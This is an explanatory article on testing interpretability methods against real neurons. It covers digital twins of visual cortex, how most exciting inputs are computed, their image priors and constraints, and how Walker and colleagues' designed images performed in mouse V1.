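# Testing interpretability methods on real neurons: most exciting inputs, digital twins of visual cortex and feature visualization

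## What are a cortical neuron, its digital twin and a most exciting input?

A most exciting input (MEI) is the image that a computer model of a neuron predicts will drive that neuron most strongly, within set limits on contrast. The model is an artificial neural network trained on recordings from a living animal, and is called a digital twin of the recorded neurons. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and Tolias (2019) recorded thousands of neurons while a mouse looked at photographs, trained a network overnight to predict the responses, and computed an MEI for each of 150 chosen neurons. Over the following days, they showed the mouse these images and recorded the responses of the same neurons.

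The method for computing the images came from machine learning, where Erhan and colleagues described it in a 2009 technical report. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained artificial networks, use the same method and call it feature visualization. The images are easy to produce but hard to evaluate. A living neuron seems to offer an outside check, since nobody designed it and anyone with the right microscope can measure what it does. How good the check is depends on exactly what the microscope measures.

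### Recording the response

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Signals from the eye reach the cortex at the primary visual cortex (V1). In monkeys, they then pass through areas such as V4, midway along the visual pathway, to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), near its top. Experimenters record the activity of single cells in these areas in two main ways.

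One way to record neurons is to push a thin probe lined with electrodes into the tissue. The electrodes sample the voltage outside the cells 20,000 times a second or more, and software then assigns each pulse to a cell by the shape of its waveform. The other is two-photon calcium imaging. Calcium ions flow into a neuron when it spikes, and the animal's neurons carry a protein whose fluorescence changes with the calcium level. A laser microscope that scans the tissue between one and thirty times a second can therefore film the activity of thousands of cells at once. The protocol *Longitudinal two-photon calcium imaging with ultra-large cranial window for head-fixed mice* reports that experimenters can find the same neurons again for weeks or months, which is hard to do with electrodes. Walker and colleagues needed to find the same neurons again because their images were ready only the day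 after the first recording.

But fluorescence measures spikes only indirectly. Huang, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Relationship between simultaneously recorded spiking activity and fluorescence signal*, recorded both at once in 48 neurons of mouse V1. They could detect most spikes when the microscope was zoomed in on a single cell body and the electrical recording was available to tune the detection. Under ordinary population recording conditions, software often detected fewer than 10% of isolated single spikes and about 20 to 30% of pairs. Longer bursts were much easier to detect.

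Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*, compared 41,578 neurons recorded by calcium imaging with 11,030 recorded by electrodes, in different mice that saw the same stimuli. The two methods found similar preferences, such as the stripe orientation that gave the largest response. But a larger share of neurons responded at all in the electrode data, and the imaged neurons appeared more selective. Siegle and colleagues attribute these differences to electrodes favouring very active cells and calcium signals exaggerating bursts. The agreement on preferences is reassuring for work on MEIs, though the study compared whole populations and did not match individual cells.

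### The noise ceiling

A neuron usually responds differently when the same photograph is shown twice. Part of this variability arises within the cell. Carandini (2004), in *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex*, found that the voltage inside a neuron varies rather little from one showing to the next, but the threshold for firing turns these small fluctuations into large differences in spike rate. The animal's behaviour and internal state also contribute. Akella, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding*, analysed recordings from 25 mice that repeatedly watched the same 30-second film. The electrical rhythms of the visual cortex moved between three states, each lasting about a second and a half on average, and the main influence on a cell's firing could change within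 seconds from the film to the animal's behaviour or internal state. Body movement matters less in monkeys. *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements* found that it explained very little of the variability in macaque V1 and its neighbouring areas. Sooriyaarachchi, Zhan and Baker (2025), in *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex*, found that the degree of variability also differed greatly among neurons recorded at the same moment in anaesthetized cats.

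A model whose only input is the image cannot predict this variation, so even a perfect one will score below 1. The response on a single trial is the sum of a part fixed by the image, with variance S across images, and a remainder with variance N. A model that predicts the first part exactly will correlate with single-trial responses at √(S / (S + N)), which is 0.71 when the two variances are equal. This upper limit is called the noise ceiling. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, point out that a correlation of 0.5 could come from an excellent model of a noisy cell or from a poor model of a reliable one. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the raw correlation by the ceiling, which gives the normalized correlation.

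To estimate the ceiling, experimenters repeat some images. Walker and colleagues showed 100 images ten times each, correlated the response on each trial with the mean of the other nine, and called the result the oracle. *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* describes the same procedure with twenty repeats and squared correlations. The estimate is a little low because a mean of nine noisy responses is still noisy. When S equals N, the oracle is about 0.67 instead of 0.71, and the gap is larger for noisier cells. Model scores relative to the oracle are therefore slightly too high. They can also exceed 100% if the network receives the animal's pupil size and running speed, which the oracle does not account for, so Walker and colleagues held those inputs constant when they computed the score. Their network reached 77.8% of the oracle.

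### Receptive fields, and why nobody can search for the best image by hand

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field, and the pattern within it, that the neuron responds to. For V1 neurons, the textbook pattern is an oriented edge or bar, based on the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel in the late 1950s. The standard way to draw it is as a Gabor, a striped patch that fades at its edges.

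The simplest model that gives this idea a mathematical form is the linear-nonlinear (LN) model:

r = f(w · x)

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values and w is a filter of the same size. The model multiplies the two pixel by pixel and adds up the products, and the output curve f turns the sum into a firing rate, typically by setting negative values to zero. The best image for such a neuron can be found without a search, because among images of equal contrast, the sum is largest for a scaled copy of the filter. The best image for an LN neuron with a Gabor filter is therefore that Gabor.

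Neuroscientists also use an energy model for cells that respond to stripes of a given orientation regardless of the stripes' exact position. It has two Gabor filters, a quarter of a cycle apart, and adds the squares of their outputs. Its best image is also a Gabor, so the two models can share a best image even though they perform different computations.

Both models perform rather poorly in V1, especially on natural images. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) explain why using a hypothetical neuron that responds to an edge of one polarity but tolerates small shifts in the edge's position. No single filter over the pixels can capture this behaviour, however much data one collects.

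If the neuron does not follow a simple formula, showing the animal images until one stands out would take too long. Schoppe and colleagues estimate that even a very sparse sampling of a stimulus space with d dimensions takes about 2^d stimuli. Walker and colleagues shrank their photographs to 64 by 36 pixels, which still leaves 2,304 dimensions, and 2^2304 is a number with almost 700 digits. This overstates the problem, because neighbouring pixels in real pictures resemble each other, but even twenty dimensions would call for about a million images. At the pace of that experiment (half a second per image and a short pause), showing a million images would take nearly eleven days without a break. The first day's recording, with 6,000 presentations, took about an hour and a half. Some methods choose each stimulus based on the last response, but Walker and colleagues judged the existing ones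 impractical, because experimenters can collect too few responses from any one cell or must restrict the images in advance.

### The digital twin

Because time with the animal is limited, experimenters use it to collect data for fitting a model, then search for the most exciting input in the model, where a trial takes almost no time. They call measurements in the living animal *in vivo* and computations in the model *in silico*.

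A digital twin in this sense learns the relation between a stimulus and the responses of particular recorded neurons. It is narrower than the name suggests, since it contains no synapses, cell types or wiring. It usually has two parts. The core is a deep network, shared by all the neurons, that turns the image into a large set of visual features. The readout is separate for each neuron: it looks up the features at one position, the centre of that neuron's receptive field, and takes a weighted sum of them. In outline, the predicted response of neuron i is

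r_i = f(w_i · φ(x, p_i) + b_i)

where φ(x, p_i) is the list of features that the core computes at position p_i, and the weights w_i, the position and the constant b_i belong to neuron i alone. This has the look of an LN model, with features in place of pixels. The division of labour addresses a shortage of data. Oliver, Ocker and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling mouse visual cortex*, describe the difficulty: the relation between stimulus and response is high-dimensional and nonlinear, while the data from any single neuron are few and noisy. With a shared core, thousands of neurons contribute to learning the hard nonlinear part. Some researchers save data in another way and take the core from a network already trained to recognise objects, an approach known as task-driven to set it apart from the data-driven kind that Walker and colleagues used.

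The leading example today is the model of mouse visual cortex that Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature* as *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. It comes from the group of Andreas Tolias, who was also the senior author of the 2019 study, and it takes in video instead of still pictures. To train the core, the team pooled more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice and about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*, reports that the mice watched action films such as *Mad Max*. Two other modules correct for where the eye is looking and for the animal's running and pupil size. The team then froze the core and fitted only the remaining parts to mice not used to train it.

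With pooling, the new twins needed less than 30 minutes of recording per mouse to pass a median normalized correlation of 0.65 on unseen videos, while networks trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour. The new twins also predicted responses to moving Gabors, flashing dots and drifting noise better than the single-mouse networks, although they had been trained only on natural video. In a separate test on about 30,000 neurons in three mice, the team measured each neuron's preferred orientation in both the animal and the twin. For the 11% of neurons with the sharpest tuning in the twin, the median difference between the two measurements was 4 degrees.

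Although these results are strong, the twin accounts for only about 42% of the variance that any model could explain in a typical neuron (the square of its normalized correlation of 0.65). Wang and colleagues also note that their model covers only parts of the mouse visual system, and only while the animal passively watches a screen.

A digital twin that accurately predicts responses to unseen film clips may still fail on an image that an optimizer has built to drive one neuron as strongly as possible. Such an image can lie far from anything in the training data, where deep networks often make errors, so the prediction needs to be tested in the animal. In a closed loop, or inception loop, experimenters record responses, fit a model, use it to design images and show them to the same neurons. They design the images by activation maximization, which means changing an input in small steps to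 raise the activity of a chosen model neuron. The same procedure applied to a unit, a single neuron or channel inside an artificial network, produces a feature visualization.

### Three senses of "ground truth"

People who favor the closed loop as a test of interpretability methods often say that the brain provides "ground truth", which can mean at least three things.

Response truth is a neuron's measured activity when it is shown a particular image. Neurophysiologists mostly use "ground truth" in this sense. Huang and colleagues call their electrical recordings ground truth for the fluorescence signal, and in the study of simple and complex cells, "ground truth" is a neuron's average response over nineteen repeats.

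Description truth is the correct account of what a cell encodes, such as a vertical edge, dark on the left, anywhere within a small patch of the visual field. An interpretability researcher who concludes from a feature visualization that a unit detects dog snouts is making a claim about what the unit encodes.

Mechanism truth is the known computation that produces the response, meaning which inputs reach the cell, with what weights, and what the cell does with them. A digital twin does not provide it, because training does not force the network to compute its predictions the way the cortex computes responses. Researchers can, however, inspect every weight in the twin, and Mineault and colleagues list the ability to analyze twins with interpretability tools as one of their advantages.

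A recording directly provides only response truth, and calcium imaging measures even that through an indirect signal. In the two textbook models of V1, an LN neuron and an energy-model neuron with matching filters both respond maximally to the same Gabor, so the experimenter can't tell from that response which kind of neuron it is. Swapping the Gabor's light and dark stripes would distinguish them, because the LN neuron would stop responding and the energy-model neuron would respond as before. Measured responses can therefore be evidence against a description or a mechanism if the experimenter chooses images that would expose the error. Showing a neuron only the image that should excite it most is a much narrower test. Interpretability tools are meant to provide descriptions and mechanisms, which raises the question of whether response truth can validate them.

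## How is an image designed to excite one neuron?

Later studies changed many of Walker and colleagues' settings, but still trained a network on recorded responses and then used it to search for images. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) used the same network architecture and training, and reported the size of each part of the network.

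### Building the digital twin

Walker and colleagues reduced each response to one number, the activity they inferred from the fluorescence between 50 and 550 milliseconds after the image appeared. The network has to predict that number for every neuron from a greyscale photograph of 64 by 36 pixels. It consists of a core, a readout, a shifter and a modulator.

The core is a stack of three convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image and computes how well each filter matches the patch beneath it at every position. Because each filter is reused across the image, the network does not have to learn the same edge detector separately for every location. The first layer has 32 filters of 15 by 15 pixels. Each of the next two has 32 filters of 7 by 7, which work on the output of earlier layers, so a feature in the third layer depends on a patch of the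 image 27 pixels across. After each layer, an output curve leaves positive values unchanged and compresses negative ones towards −1. Without these curves, the three rounds of filtering would be equivalent to one larger filter, and the whole network would be an LN model. Walker and colleagues also built a version without the curves as a control.

Together the three layers provide 96 features at each position. Giving each neuron a weight for every feature at every position would take about 220,000 weights per neuron, far more than a few thousand training images can determine. The point readout instead uses the features at a single location, and the network has to learn where that location is. The features at one point don't show whether a better point lies ten pixels away, so the network also reads from blurred copies of the features, in which information from distant positions has spread to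 the current one. In the version that Ding and colleagues used, the core has 157,920 parameters and each neuron adds only 579: 96 weights at each of six scales, two coordinates and a constant.

Training a mouse to hold its gaze still is impractical, and when the eye moves, the same photograph falls on a different part of the retina. The shifter, a small network, corrects for this by converting pupil position into a horizontal and vertical shift and moving every neuron's readout point by that amount on each trial. The shift is learned during training by improving the twin's predictions, so nobody has to calibrate the eye camera against the screen. Without this correction, the twin would average over many gaze positions and make a sharply tuned neuron look blurred.

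The modulator accounts for the mouse's state. It computes a positive gain for each neuron from the mouse's running speed, its pupil size and the rate at which the pupil is changing, then multiplies the readout's prediction by that gain. This keeps the core from attributing a burst of activity to a photograph when the burst came from the mouse starting to run. Since the gain only scales the response, it cannot change which image excites the neuron most, so the same MEI applies whether the mouse is resting or running. If running did change the pattern a neuron preferred, this twin could not represent the change.

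### Training on single noisy responses

The mouse saw each training photograph only once. Walker and colleagues used 4,477 photographs to fit the weights and held back 523 to monitor the fit. They measured the error with the Poisson loss, averaged over m neurons:

(1/m) Σ (r̂ − r log r̂)

Here r is the recorded response and r̂ the prediction. The slope of the loss with respect to the prediction is (r̂ − r)/r̂, so the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the response. Dividing by r̂ suits neural data because random spiking is commonly modeled as a Poisson process, in which the variance of the spike count equals its mean. Predicting 3 when the response was 1 raises the loss above its minimum about five times as much as predicting 12 when it was 10. A squared error would penalize both mistakes equally, and the strongest responses, which vary the most, would dominate the fit.

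A network this flexible will eventually fit the noise in individual trials, so the team used early stopping to limit overfitting. During training, they tracked the correlation between predicted and recorded responses on the 523 held-back photographs. When ten passes in a row brought no improvement, they restored the best version so far, reduced the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.001 and continued until progress stopped again. They also penalized rough filters in the first layer and unnecessary weights in the later ones. These steps matter because any error in the twin that raises the predicted response will distort the image that the search produces.

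The team designed images for only some neurons. They kept neurons that were in the more reliable half of the population and that both the full network and the LN model predicted fairly well. This left 206 to 346 neurons per mouse, from which they took the 150 for which the full network most outperformed the LN model. The sample therefore leans towards cells that a single linear filter describes relatively poorly, and their MEIs may not look typical of V1.

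### Two neurons with exact solutions

With the weights of the twin fixed, its prediction for one neuron is a function f of the image x. The design problem is to

maximize f(x) subject to ‖x‖ ≤ b

where x lists how far each pixel departs from mean grey, and ‖x‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared departures. The norm measures the overall strength of the pattern. For an image with an average of zero, it equals the root-mean-square (RMS) contrast, the standard deviation of the pixel values, times the square root of the number of pixels.

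Without the limit b on the image's norm, many neurons have no best image. Doubling an image's contrast doubles the drive to an LN neuron, so the search would never end. *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (2020) explains that the goal is to find a direction in the space of images, and that limiting the norm settles how far to go in that direction.

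Suppose an LN neuron has the filter w = (3, 4) and receives two-pixel images with a norm of at most 1. The image (1, 0) gives a drive of 3, and the image (0, 1) gives a drive of 4. The best image points in the same direction as the filter, so it is w divided by its length of 5, or (0.6, 0.8). Its drive is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and no other image within the norm limit reaches that value.

Gradient ascent finds the same answer in small steps. The gradient of f gives, for each pixel, how much the response would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient of an LN neuron's drive is w at every point. Starting from (1, 0), adding a tenth of the gradient gives (1.3, 0.4), and shrinking that back to norm 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29). This raises the drive from 3 to 4.04. Two more steps bring it to 4.56 and 4.80, and further steps approach 5.

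The energy model behaves differently. Suppose that

r = (w1 · x)² + (w2 · x)²

where w1 and w2 have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Any image of norm 1 in the plane that contains the two filters can be written as x = cos(φ) w1 + sin(φ) w2 for some angle φ. Its response is cos²(φ) + sin²(φ), which is always 1. Every such image is a best image. If w1 and w2 are Gabors a quarter of a cycle apart, changing φ slides the stripes along beneath a fixed envelope, so the neuron has a whole circle of MEIs.

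Gradient ascent still produces only one image, with no indication that others would excite the neuron equally. Inside the plane, the gradient at x is 2x, which points straight outward, so shrinking the image back to norm 1 exactly undoes the step. An image of random noise lies mostly outside the plane. The part outside fades with each step while the part inside keeps its direction, so the starting noise, and therefore the random seed, determines the angle φ of the finished Gabor.

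Near ties cause more trouble than exact ties, which are rare in real cells. If we multiply the first term of the energy model by 1.1, the best images are w1 and its negative, with a response of 1.1, but w2 still reaches 1, or 91% of the maximum. Searches from many starting points will nearly always end at w1 or its negative and miss w2. The same reasoning applies to a wider class of cells. *Maximally informative "stimulus energies" in the analysis of neural responses* (2012) uses a general quadratic form, xᵀQx, instead of a single filter to describe complex cells in visual cortex, motion detectors and some auditory neurons. For such a neuron, the best image of norm 1 is the leading eigenvector of Q (the direction that Q stretches most), and the second eigenvector may produce a response almost as strong.

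Walker and colleagues repeated their search from different starting images and found that the MEIs barely changed. They concluded that the selected cells had few obvious invariances, meaning few changes to the image that leave the response high. The result is evidence against other images exciting these cells equally, but weaker evidence against images that excite them almost as much. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) reports that searches from different random images often end in similar pictures in artificial networks too, even though some units respond strongly to several distinct kinds of image. Finding the other images takes a deliberate search. Ding and colleagues searched for sets of images that all drove a simulated neuron strongly while differing as much as possible. For LN-type cells they got the same Gabor repeatedly, and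 for energy-type cells they got Gabors with their stripes in different positions.

### From white noise to a picture

The search starts from white noise, an image in which each pixel has an independent random value. Starting from a Gabor or a photograph would build in a guess about what the neuron prefers. The computer then calculates the gradient by working backwards through the twin and adds it to the image, repeating this until the predicted response stops rising. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

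Simply maximizing activation tends to produce patterns like adversarial examples, which are images that exploit quirks of a network (Cadena, 2018, *Diverse feature visualizations of early layers of CNNs*). In artificial image classifiers, the result is often fine-grained noise that looks meaningless to a person but strongly activates the chosen unit. A digital twin trained on photographs can fail in the same way. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so the training data contain little information about how a neuron responds to pixel-by-pixel noise, and the network's predictions for such noise are partly arbitrary.

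Walker and colleagues took three measures against it. First, they averaged the gradient over four networks of the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. Averaging weakens the quirks of any one network, which the other three are unlikely to share, and preserves features that all four learned from the recordings. It does not protect against errors common to all four, which can arise because the networks have the same architecture and were trained with the same photographs.

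Second, they blurred the whole image after every step with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and they narrowed the filter as the search went on. Fine-grained noise does the most harm at the beginning, when it hides the useful part of the gradient and depends heavily on the starting image. A wide blur at that stage lets the coarse layout form first. If the blur stayed wide, it would also erase fine detail that the neuron really responds to.

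Third, they damped fine detail in the gradient. The Fourier transform splits a picture into stripe patterns of different spatial frequencies, from coarse to fine. Before adding the gradient to the image, the team scaled each of its frequencies roughly in proportion to (ωx² + ωy²)^(−α), where ωx and ωy are the horizontal and vertical frequencies. With α = 0.1, a pattern ten times finer than another gets about 63% of the other's weight. The blur removes fine noise already in the image, and this filter slows its return at the next step. The team chose 0.1 by looking at the resulting images, so this step depends on human judgement about what an MEI should look like.

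After the search, the researchers gave all images the same mean luminance and RMS contrast. Otherwise an MEI could excite the animal's neuron more than another image just by being brighter or having stronger contrast, and the comparison would not show whether its pattern mattered.

Ding and colleagues use a simpler procedure. They run 1,000 steps, smooth only the gradient (with a fixed-width Gaussian), and reset the image to a mean of 0 and an RMS contrast of 0.25 after every step. Resetting at every step matters because the 2019 search could settle on an image at one contrast, which the final matching then rescaled to another. This makes no difference for an LN neuron, whose best direction is the same at every contrast. But a neuron with a more complicated response may prefer different patterns at low and high contrast, so the rescaled image may no longer be the optimum at the contrast the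 animal sees.

### The mask

An MEI for a V1 neuron usually fills only part of the screen, and the surrounding pixels contain faint remnants of the search. Walker and colleagues therefore computed a mask covering about the smallest region that keeps 90% of the predicted response. They selected the pixels that departed most from the mean and drew the tightest convex outline around them. They softened the edge with a two-pixel blur, replaced everything outside with the mean grey and ran the masked image through the twin. Then they trimmed the outline slightly on all sides and tried again, stopping the first time the predicted response fell below 90% of its initial value.

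Ding and colleagues build their mask from the picture alone. They threshold it, keep the largest connected region, draw its convex outline and soften the edge. Their mask shows where the picture has strong contrast, whereas the 2019 mask also reflects how much response the twin predicts from the region inside it. A fixed threshold on pixel values is easier to compute, but it could keep high-contrast pixels that have little effect on the neuron.

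The mask also allows a fair comparison with photographs. Walker and colleagues cropped 5,000 new photographs with each neuron's mask, matched their luminance and contrast, and used the twin to find the patch with the highest predicted response. Many of these patches looked strikingly similar to the neuron's MEI. The photographs had not been smoothed, so the similarity is useful evidence that the features in the MEIs did not come from the smoothing. However, both searches relied on the twin's predictions, so an error in the twin could lead both to the same wrong feature.

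### How much of the picture comes from the constraints

A limit on pixel values can change the best image while barely reducing the response, as the two-pixel neuron shows. If we keep w = (3, 4) and the norm limit of 1 but also cap each pixel at 0.7, because a screen has a maximum brightness, the best image becomes (0.7, 0.7), with a drive of 4.9. The drive falls by only 2%, but the image loses its only feature, the difference between the two pixels. Anyone judging the neuron by this image would conclude that it prefers uniform brightness.

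*A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, a study of output cells in the mouse retina, used a short film clip with a green and an ultraviolet channel as the input. It rescaled the clip to a norm of 30 at each step and limited its values to the range of the films used for training. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus*, which studies signals from the retina to a midbrain area, used a norm limit of 50. The two norms are hard to compare directly because the clips differ in size. Dividing each norm by the square root of the number of values in its clip gives a typical strength per value, in that study's units.

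| Study | What the search designs | Networks averaged | Limit | Strength per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | image, 64 × 36 pixels | 4 | RMS contrast 0.25 (a norm of 12) | 0.25 |
| *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* | 50 frames, 18 × 16 pixels, two colours | 5 | norm 30, plus a limit on each value | 0.18 |
| *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* | 40 frames, 64 × 36 pixels | 3 | norm 50 | 0.16 |

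Ding and colleagues based their contrast limit on the training photographs, because the mathematics does not determine the best value. They averaged the masks of thousands of MEIs and measured the typical contrast of the photographs inside the average mask. An image with much higher contrast would fall outside the range the twin was trained on. This is a good reason for the limit, but the resulting picture shows only what the neuron prefers at that contrast.

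A limit on the whole image also means that larger patterns must be fainter. If a pattern spreads over four times as many pixels, each pixel can have only half the contrast. A neuron that responds to both a large faint texture and a small bold edge may therefore have either one as its MEI, depending on b.

The image prior, meaning any constraint that keeps optimized images smooth or natural-looking, has a similar influence. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, which applies the method to models of human brain scans, describes the prior as a way to restrict the search to a suitable subset of images. Sinzlab's public software package for computing MEIs leaves that choice to its users. Its introductory example specifies random noise, a step size and 1,000 iterations, with no smoothing and no contrast limit.

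To control for the effect of their prior, Walker and colleagues ran the same procedure on the LN control network, which should produce a smoothed version of the linear filter. The resulting images lacked the fine detail of the MEIs, and some looked like ordinary Gabors. Because the smoothing was the same for both, the sharp corners and checkerboards in the MEIs must come from the nonlinear part of the twin. The control cannot reveal detail that the smoothing removed from both kinds of image.

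A prior can also be imposed by optimizing a three-dimensional object instead of pixels, as *Beyond Pixels* (2025) does for model neurons of macaque V4. The search adjusts the object's shape, surface texture and pose using a differentiable renderer, a program that draws the object and passes gradients from the predicted response back to these settings. The resulting objects resembled the ordinary MEIs of the same model neurons and drove those neurons strongly. Because the scene has a light source, the researchers could also vary the lighting and compute its effect on the predicted response. However, the search produces an object even for a neuron that responds to a flat texture. The resemblance to the pixel-based images is reassuring for the neurons shown, but both searches relied on a model of V4, and only recordings could confirm that the real cells respond to solid shape.

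### Letting the neuron steer the search

All these methods need a network because recording from a living neuron gives its response but not its gradient. One could estimate the gradient in the animal by brightening one pixel at a time and recording the change in response. With 2,304 pixels and about 0.9 seconds per image, including the pause, one step would take roughly 35 minutes and a search of 1,000 steps would take 24 days. The effect of a single pixel would also be too small to detect above the trial-to-trial noise. The digital twin gives the gradient for all 2,304 pixels in one backward calculation. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* used this approach even for simulated neurons. It simulated about 67,000 spiking neurons of mouse V1, trained a separate convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses to photographs, and followed that network's gradient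 to the MEIs.

The alternative is a search that needs no gradient. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) describes XDream, which combines an image generator with a genetic algorithm. The generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. The animal looks at pictures generated from an initial set of codes while experimenters record from the neuron, and the neuron's response to each picture becomes the score of its code. The algorithm keeps the codes with high scores, mixes them, adds small random changes and generates the next set of pictures. Over many rounds, the pictures evolve towards what the neuron responds to, without any model of the neuron. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019) reports using the method in the macaque visual cortex.

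The generator makes the search feasible because a small change to its input code alters the whole picture in a coordinated way, for example by bending a contour or shifting a colour, whereas random changes to individual pixels nearly always produce more noise. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* describes a generator trained to reconstruct a photograph from the activity it causes in one layer of CaffeNet, an artificial network for recognizing objects. Nguyen and colleagues, who used such a generator with gradients to study artificial networks, report that the code has 4,096 numbers. That is more than the number of pixels in the mouse experiment, but far fewer than the roughly 155,000 values in a colour image of the size CaffeNet takes in.

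The image prior therefore remains even without the twin. The evolved picture is the best the search found among the images the generator can produce, so a pattern outside that range will never appear, however strongly the neuron would respond to it. The range is fairly wide, because the generator's training covered only some of the possible codes, and the rest can produce contours, spots and textures that resemble no particular object. This makes it better suited to a neuron with unfamiliar preferences than a generator that produces only recognizable things.

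The live search has one clear advantage over the twin. It scores every image by the real neuron's response, so it is not exposed to errors in a model. Noise can still mislead it, because an image that coincides with a chance burst of spikes gets a high score, and the mistake becomes apparent only after the algorithm has shown that image's descendants. The search also uses recording time at every step. *Visual prototypes* evolved images for one recording site at a time, whereas Walker and colleagues collected the data for all their images in a single recording session, which would have served for many more neurons.

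## Do the designed images excite the real neurons?

In mouse V1, most of the designed images excite their neurons, usually more strongly than the images they are compared with. These comparisons are needed because a neuron might respond equally well to something simpler than its MEI. Walker and colleagues compared each MEI with a picture of the neuron's linear filter, the best Gabor and the best piece of a photograph. Other groups have tested designed images in macaques, mainly in V4 and IT, and one group searched for the images without any model of the neurons.

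### Which mouse neurons took part

Walker and colleagues recorded more than 2,000 neurons in each of five mice. All were excitatory cells, which raise the activity of the cells they connect to, in a layer near the surface of V1. On the first day, each mouse saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 photographs ten times. On a later day, it saw 150 MEIs and 150 pictures of linear filters, 20 times each in random order, and the 100 repeated photographs again. This session had 7,000 presentations and took about an hour and three quarters of viewing. Three of the five mice repeated it on another day.

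The later sessions are useful only if the researchers record from the same cells. Each day, they took a detailed three-dimensional picture of the tissue and used it to match cells by position. They then confirmed that the matched cells responded similarly to the same repeated photographs on different days. A wrong match would mean testing an MEI on a neuron it wasn't designed for, which would normally make the MEI look worse. Matching errors therefore can't explain the successes, though they may account for a few of the failures.

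Walker and colleagues chose 150 neurons in each mouse, fewer than 8% of those recorded. They considered only reliable cells that both networks predicted fairly well, meaning those in the top 30% for each network's score relative to the oracle. From these, they took the cells for which the full network most outperformed the LN model. To avoid counting the same cell twice, they skipped any cell within 20 micrometres of one already chosen.

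Choosing repeatable cells helps in every comparison, because 20 showings are enough to detect smaller differences in a steady cell than in an erratic one. Choosing cells that the full network predicts well also favours the MEIs, which can only be as good as the twin that produced them. The final ranking picks the cells that a single filter explains least well relative to the full network, which favours the MEIs over linear filters and, less directly, over Gabors. It has no obvious effect on the comparison with photographs, since the photographs were also chosen using the twin.

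Requiring the LN model to do well too could bias the result in the opposite direction, because it removes cells that a linear filter predicts badly, and some of those might have shown an even larger advantage for the MEI. The selection could not have created an advantage from noise in the first day's data, because the comparisons used new recordings. The percentages that follow apply to a well-predicted minority of V1 cells, and this experiment doesn't show what they would be for the rest.

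### The MEI against the linear filter

Walker and colleagues examined each neuron's responses to all 150 MEIs designed for its mouse, 149 of which targeted other neurons. The MEIs consistently evoked higher activity in their target neurons, and few of the other images raised a neuron's activity above its baseline. They then correlated the twin's predictions for these images with each neuron's recorded responses. The correlation averaged 0.68 over the 750 neurons and reached 0.89 in one example neuron. Because most of the images evoked almost no response, a few strong responses probably account for much of this correlation. The correlation is good evidence that the twin can predict which few images will excite a neuron, but weaker evidence that it can rank those images correctly.

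The linear filter image came from the LN control network, with the same optimization, brightness and contrast as the MEI. Of the 750 neurons in the five mice, 569 responded more strongly to their MEI. The difference was statistically significant in 228 of them, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if the neuron responded equally to both images. Only ten neurons responded significantly more to the linear filter. The test would produce about 19 such results by chance if no neuron had a real preference, so these ten are not evidence that the MEI failed for any of those neurons.

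| Rival image | Neurons | Stronger response to the MEI | Significantly stronger to the MEI | Significantly stronger to the rival | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter (five mice) | 750 | 569 (76%) | 228 (30%) | 10 (1%) | 512 (68%) |
| Best Gabor (one mouse) | 150 | 131 (87%) | 93 (62%) | 2 (1%) | 55 (37%) |
| Best masked photograph (one mouse) | 150 | 114 (76%) | 52 (35%) | 11 (7%) | 87 (58%) |
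| The same photograph, full-field (one mouse) | 150 | 102 (68%) | 62 (41%) | 11 (7%) | 77 (51%) |

The more important limit on the result is that, for about two thirds of the neurons, the recordings could not separate the MEI from the linear filter. Many of these cells may have a small preference that trial-to-trial noise hides. If they had no preference, they should split evenly, but 341 of the 512 leaned towards the MEI and 171 towards the filter. A test on all 750 neurons together left almost no doubt that MEIs evoke stronger responses on average. For any one cell, however, these data usually cannot show whether the MEI is better than the linear filter.

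The MEIs excited the neurons more than the LN model's filters did, even though they were less accurate as linear filters. Walker and colleagues tested the accuracy by using each picture as a filter. They multiplied it with each of 100 photographs, added up the products, and compared the ranking of the sums with the ranking of the neuron's real responses. The LN model's filters predicted the responses better than the MEIs did. A less accurate filter can be a stronger stimulus only if the neuron's response is nonlinear. The researchers also trained an LN model on the twin's predicted responses instead of the recorded ones. Its filters looked virtually identical to those from the real recordings, so the twin had captured the linear part of the neurons' behaviour as well.

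### The MEI against the best Gabor

Walker and colleagues call the comparison with linear filters a stringent test of the standard models of V1, because they hold that the linear filter and the best image are identical in those models. This is true of an LN neuron but doubtful for an energy-model neuron, which responds equally to a pattern and to the same pattern with light and dark swapped. The two responses cancel out in a linear fit and leave almost no filter. A Gabor is a fairer comparison, since it can be the best image under both models.

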